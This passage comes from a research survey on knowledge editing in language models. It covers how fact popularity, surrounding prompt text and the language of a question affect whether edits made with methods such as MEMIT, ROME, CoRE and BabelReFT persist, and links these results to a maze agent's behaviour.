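The damage spread to distant facts. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-9B, the model's answers became wrong for 93.9 per cent of the facts one link away and 74.6 per cent of those five links away. Training the model to preserve its behaviour on a few popular facts reduced average damage from 79.8 to 68.0 per cent. Using rare facts reduced it to 71.6 per cent, and using random ones reduced it to 74.7 per cent. Since rare facts worked better than random ones, popularity cannot be the only property that matters.

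*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) provides evidence for the opposite view. After a broad weight edit that did not target particular facts, the model's recall changed least for common relations, such as a country's largest city. The two results may be compatible, because this study ranked whole relations, using only an approximation of frequency, whereas Zhang and colleagues ranked answers.

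| Study | Measure of coverage or popularity | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | Training steps that mention the subject and answer in the same passage | The pair |
| Ma and colleagues | Monthly page views, or links in the Wikidata database | The subject |
| Ma and colleagues | Two-link paths between subject and answer in Wikidata | The pair |
| Cohen and colleagues | Whether the subject's page was among the most viewed | The subject |
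| Zhang and colleagues | Number of facts in the graph with the same answer | The answer |

Only Gottesman and colleagues counted training text, and they found that their count predicted a model's recall better than page views did. But a passage can mention France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital. The other measures are less direct. A footballer's page may get millions of views even though few training passages mention the player's birthplace, and "United States" is the answer to many obscure questions.

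*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) used another measure, a fact's position in a hierarchy from general to specific. The most specific facts were usually the easiest to edit. With the largest biology training set, accuracy was 40.5 per cent for the most specific facts and 20.3 per cent for the most general. General facts may appear in more text, but the study did not measure this.

### Text that brings back the old answer

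Editing often leaves the old answer available. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that a model updated by fine-tuning can write the new answer but still judge both the old and new answers correct when asked to verify them. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 chat with edited models about related subjects without revealing the new answer. In 19 of 50 conversations, the edited model returned to the original answer. One model had been edited to name Richard Dawkins as the author of *Misery*, and its replies became confused when the conversation turned to his work as a biologist.

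Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT and with their own method, CoRE. They tested the edits by placing one sentence before the edited question.

| Sentence before the question | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Contains a word related to the new answer | 88.0% | 93.2% |
| Contains a word related to the subject | 82.2% | 89.0% |
| Contains a word related to the old answer | 72.7% | 83.1% |
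| Contains the old answer | 46.4% | 55.4% |

For example, after an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, a preceding question about the iPhone can make the model answer Apple again. Success fell to 72.7 per cent with rare words related to the old answer, but only to 88.0 per cent with common ones. Random sentences also reduced success less, so the extra text alone does not explain the failures.

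These tests change only the prompt, so they show that strengthening the old answer can make an edit fail. The scoring rule may explain part of the sharp drop in the last row, since a model that repeats the old answer from the preceding sentence fails even if it also gives the new one.

CoRE builds each edit using a wider range of preceding text, including text about the old answer, and penalizes differences between the resulting activations. When the sentence contained a word related to the old answer, the wider range of text alone raised success from 72.7 to 80.1 per cent, and adding the penalty raised it to 83.1 per cent. More varied examples therefore made the edit more robust, although the model's original training was the same.

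An edit can also depend too much on its context. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that models edited with a whole passage struggle to recall the new facts without it. Earlier sentences in the passage make later facts easier to predict, so training can appear to succeed before the model has learned those facts.

### Edits tested in other languages

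An edit made in English can fail when the same question is asked in another language. Green and colleagues made 1,042 edits to Llama 3.1 in English, one after another, and tested them in several languages. They compared fine-tuning with their method, BabelReFT, which detects the subject's name in any of the languages and changes the activations at the name's tokens. The table gives reliability scores out of 100.

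| Method | English | Italian | French | Japanese | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 63.8 | 33.8 | 25.9 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| BabelReFT | 98.5 | 64.4 | 49.9 | 19.4 | 2.2 |

The low Burmese scores fit the coverage hypothesis. BabelReFT applies the edit whenever it recognizes the name, so a failure to apply the edit is a less likely cause. Its score of 2.2 suggests that the model either responded weakly to the edit or could not write the answer in Burmese.

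Verma and colleagues traced failures to transfer edits between languages to the geometry of the model's activations. They measured $\alpha$, the share of an English edit's intended change that carried over to a second language. It peaked at about 0.4 for German but stayed below 0.08 at every layer for Hindi and Urdu. The change needed in the second language also pointed in a largely different direction from the English edit. Training the model to align its activations across languages raised $\alpha$ substantially but only partly improved the transfer of edits.

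How well a language is covered does not predict these results well. With ROME on one dataset, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 61.5 per cent of edits in Urdu and 51.3 per cent in Chinese, although far more Chinese text is available online. German scored 82.8 per cent, higher than the 76.1 per cent for English, so the score must depend on more than how much of the edit carries over. For example, the old answer may have been less probable in German before the edit.

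*CLM-Bench* (2026) found that Chinese and English edits of the same fact act almost independently, so an operator can make the model give one answer in Chinese and another in English. *MLaKE* reports that edits are notably more accurate in English than in other languages.

Edits made through the prompt also transfer unevenly across languages. In *BMIKE-53*, Nie, Shao and colleagues (2024) stated facts in English and asked about them in 52 other languages. The edits transferred less well to languages that do not use the Latin alphabet, whether or not those languages belonged to the same family as English. Some of these failures were correct answers written in English, which count as wrong even though the edit worked.

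Examples of how to use an edit helped considerably. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 averaged 10.1 out of 100 on questions about consequences when given only the new fact. Eight examples of mixed kinds raised the average to 25.2, and eight examples about consequences raised it to 32.9. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) found a similar benefit from training a model on examples of edits that carry over between languages.

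### Two kinds of coverage

Coverage includes two kinds of data that affect control differently. Data that support the old behaviour make $b$ more negative, and data that teach the network to respond to the edited signal make $\Delta$ larger. This distinction largely resolves the apparent conflict between the fact-editing results and those from the maze, where control was weakest far from the agent's usual route.

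For a popular fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, thousands of training passages strengthen the usual answer but do not teach the model to change it when someone states a different capital. Similarly, the maze agent's training strengthened its tendency to go to the top-right corner and gave it no practice at reaching cheese elsewhere. When the target is remote, the corner therefore probably competes strongly with it, and the agent probably responds weakly to the edit. For an obscure fact, the original answer competes only weakly with the new one, and the model can still follow a statement in the prompt because it learned to do so from other text.

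Edits often fade when the model is trained further. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that one reason is that pretraining expresses each fact in many ways, whereas an edit often relies on a single wording. The old answer can therefore have appeared in more varied wordings, as well as more often, than the new one.

Page views and graph links cannot separate the two effects, because popular entities have both more repetition and more varied text. The LMEnt counts come closer to separating them, since they measure how often training linked the subject to the old answer. But the published comparison reports whether edits succeeded, not how far they moved the log-odds. Park and colleagues added text about the old answer to the prompt and, separately, built edits from more varied text. Their experiment can separate the effects in a finished model, but it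 cannot show how pretraining produces them.

Gottesman and colleagues released their models, checkpoints and labelled data, so researchers could measure the log-odds of the two answers for each fact, with and without the statement in the prompt, and would not need to train anything new. If repetition only strengthens the old answer, $b$ should fall as the subject and old answer appear together more often, while $\Delta$ stays about the same. A smaller $\Delta$ for frequent facts would mean that repetition also weakens the model's response to the edit.
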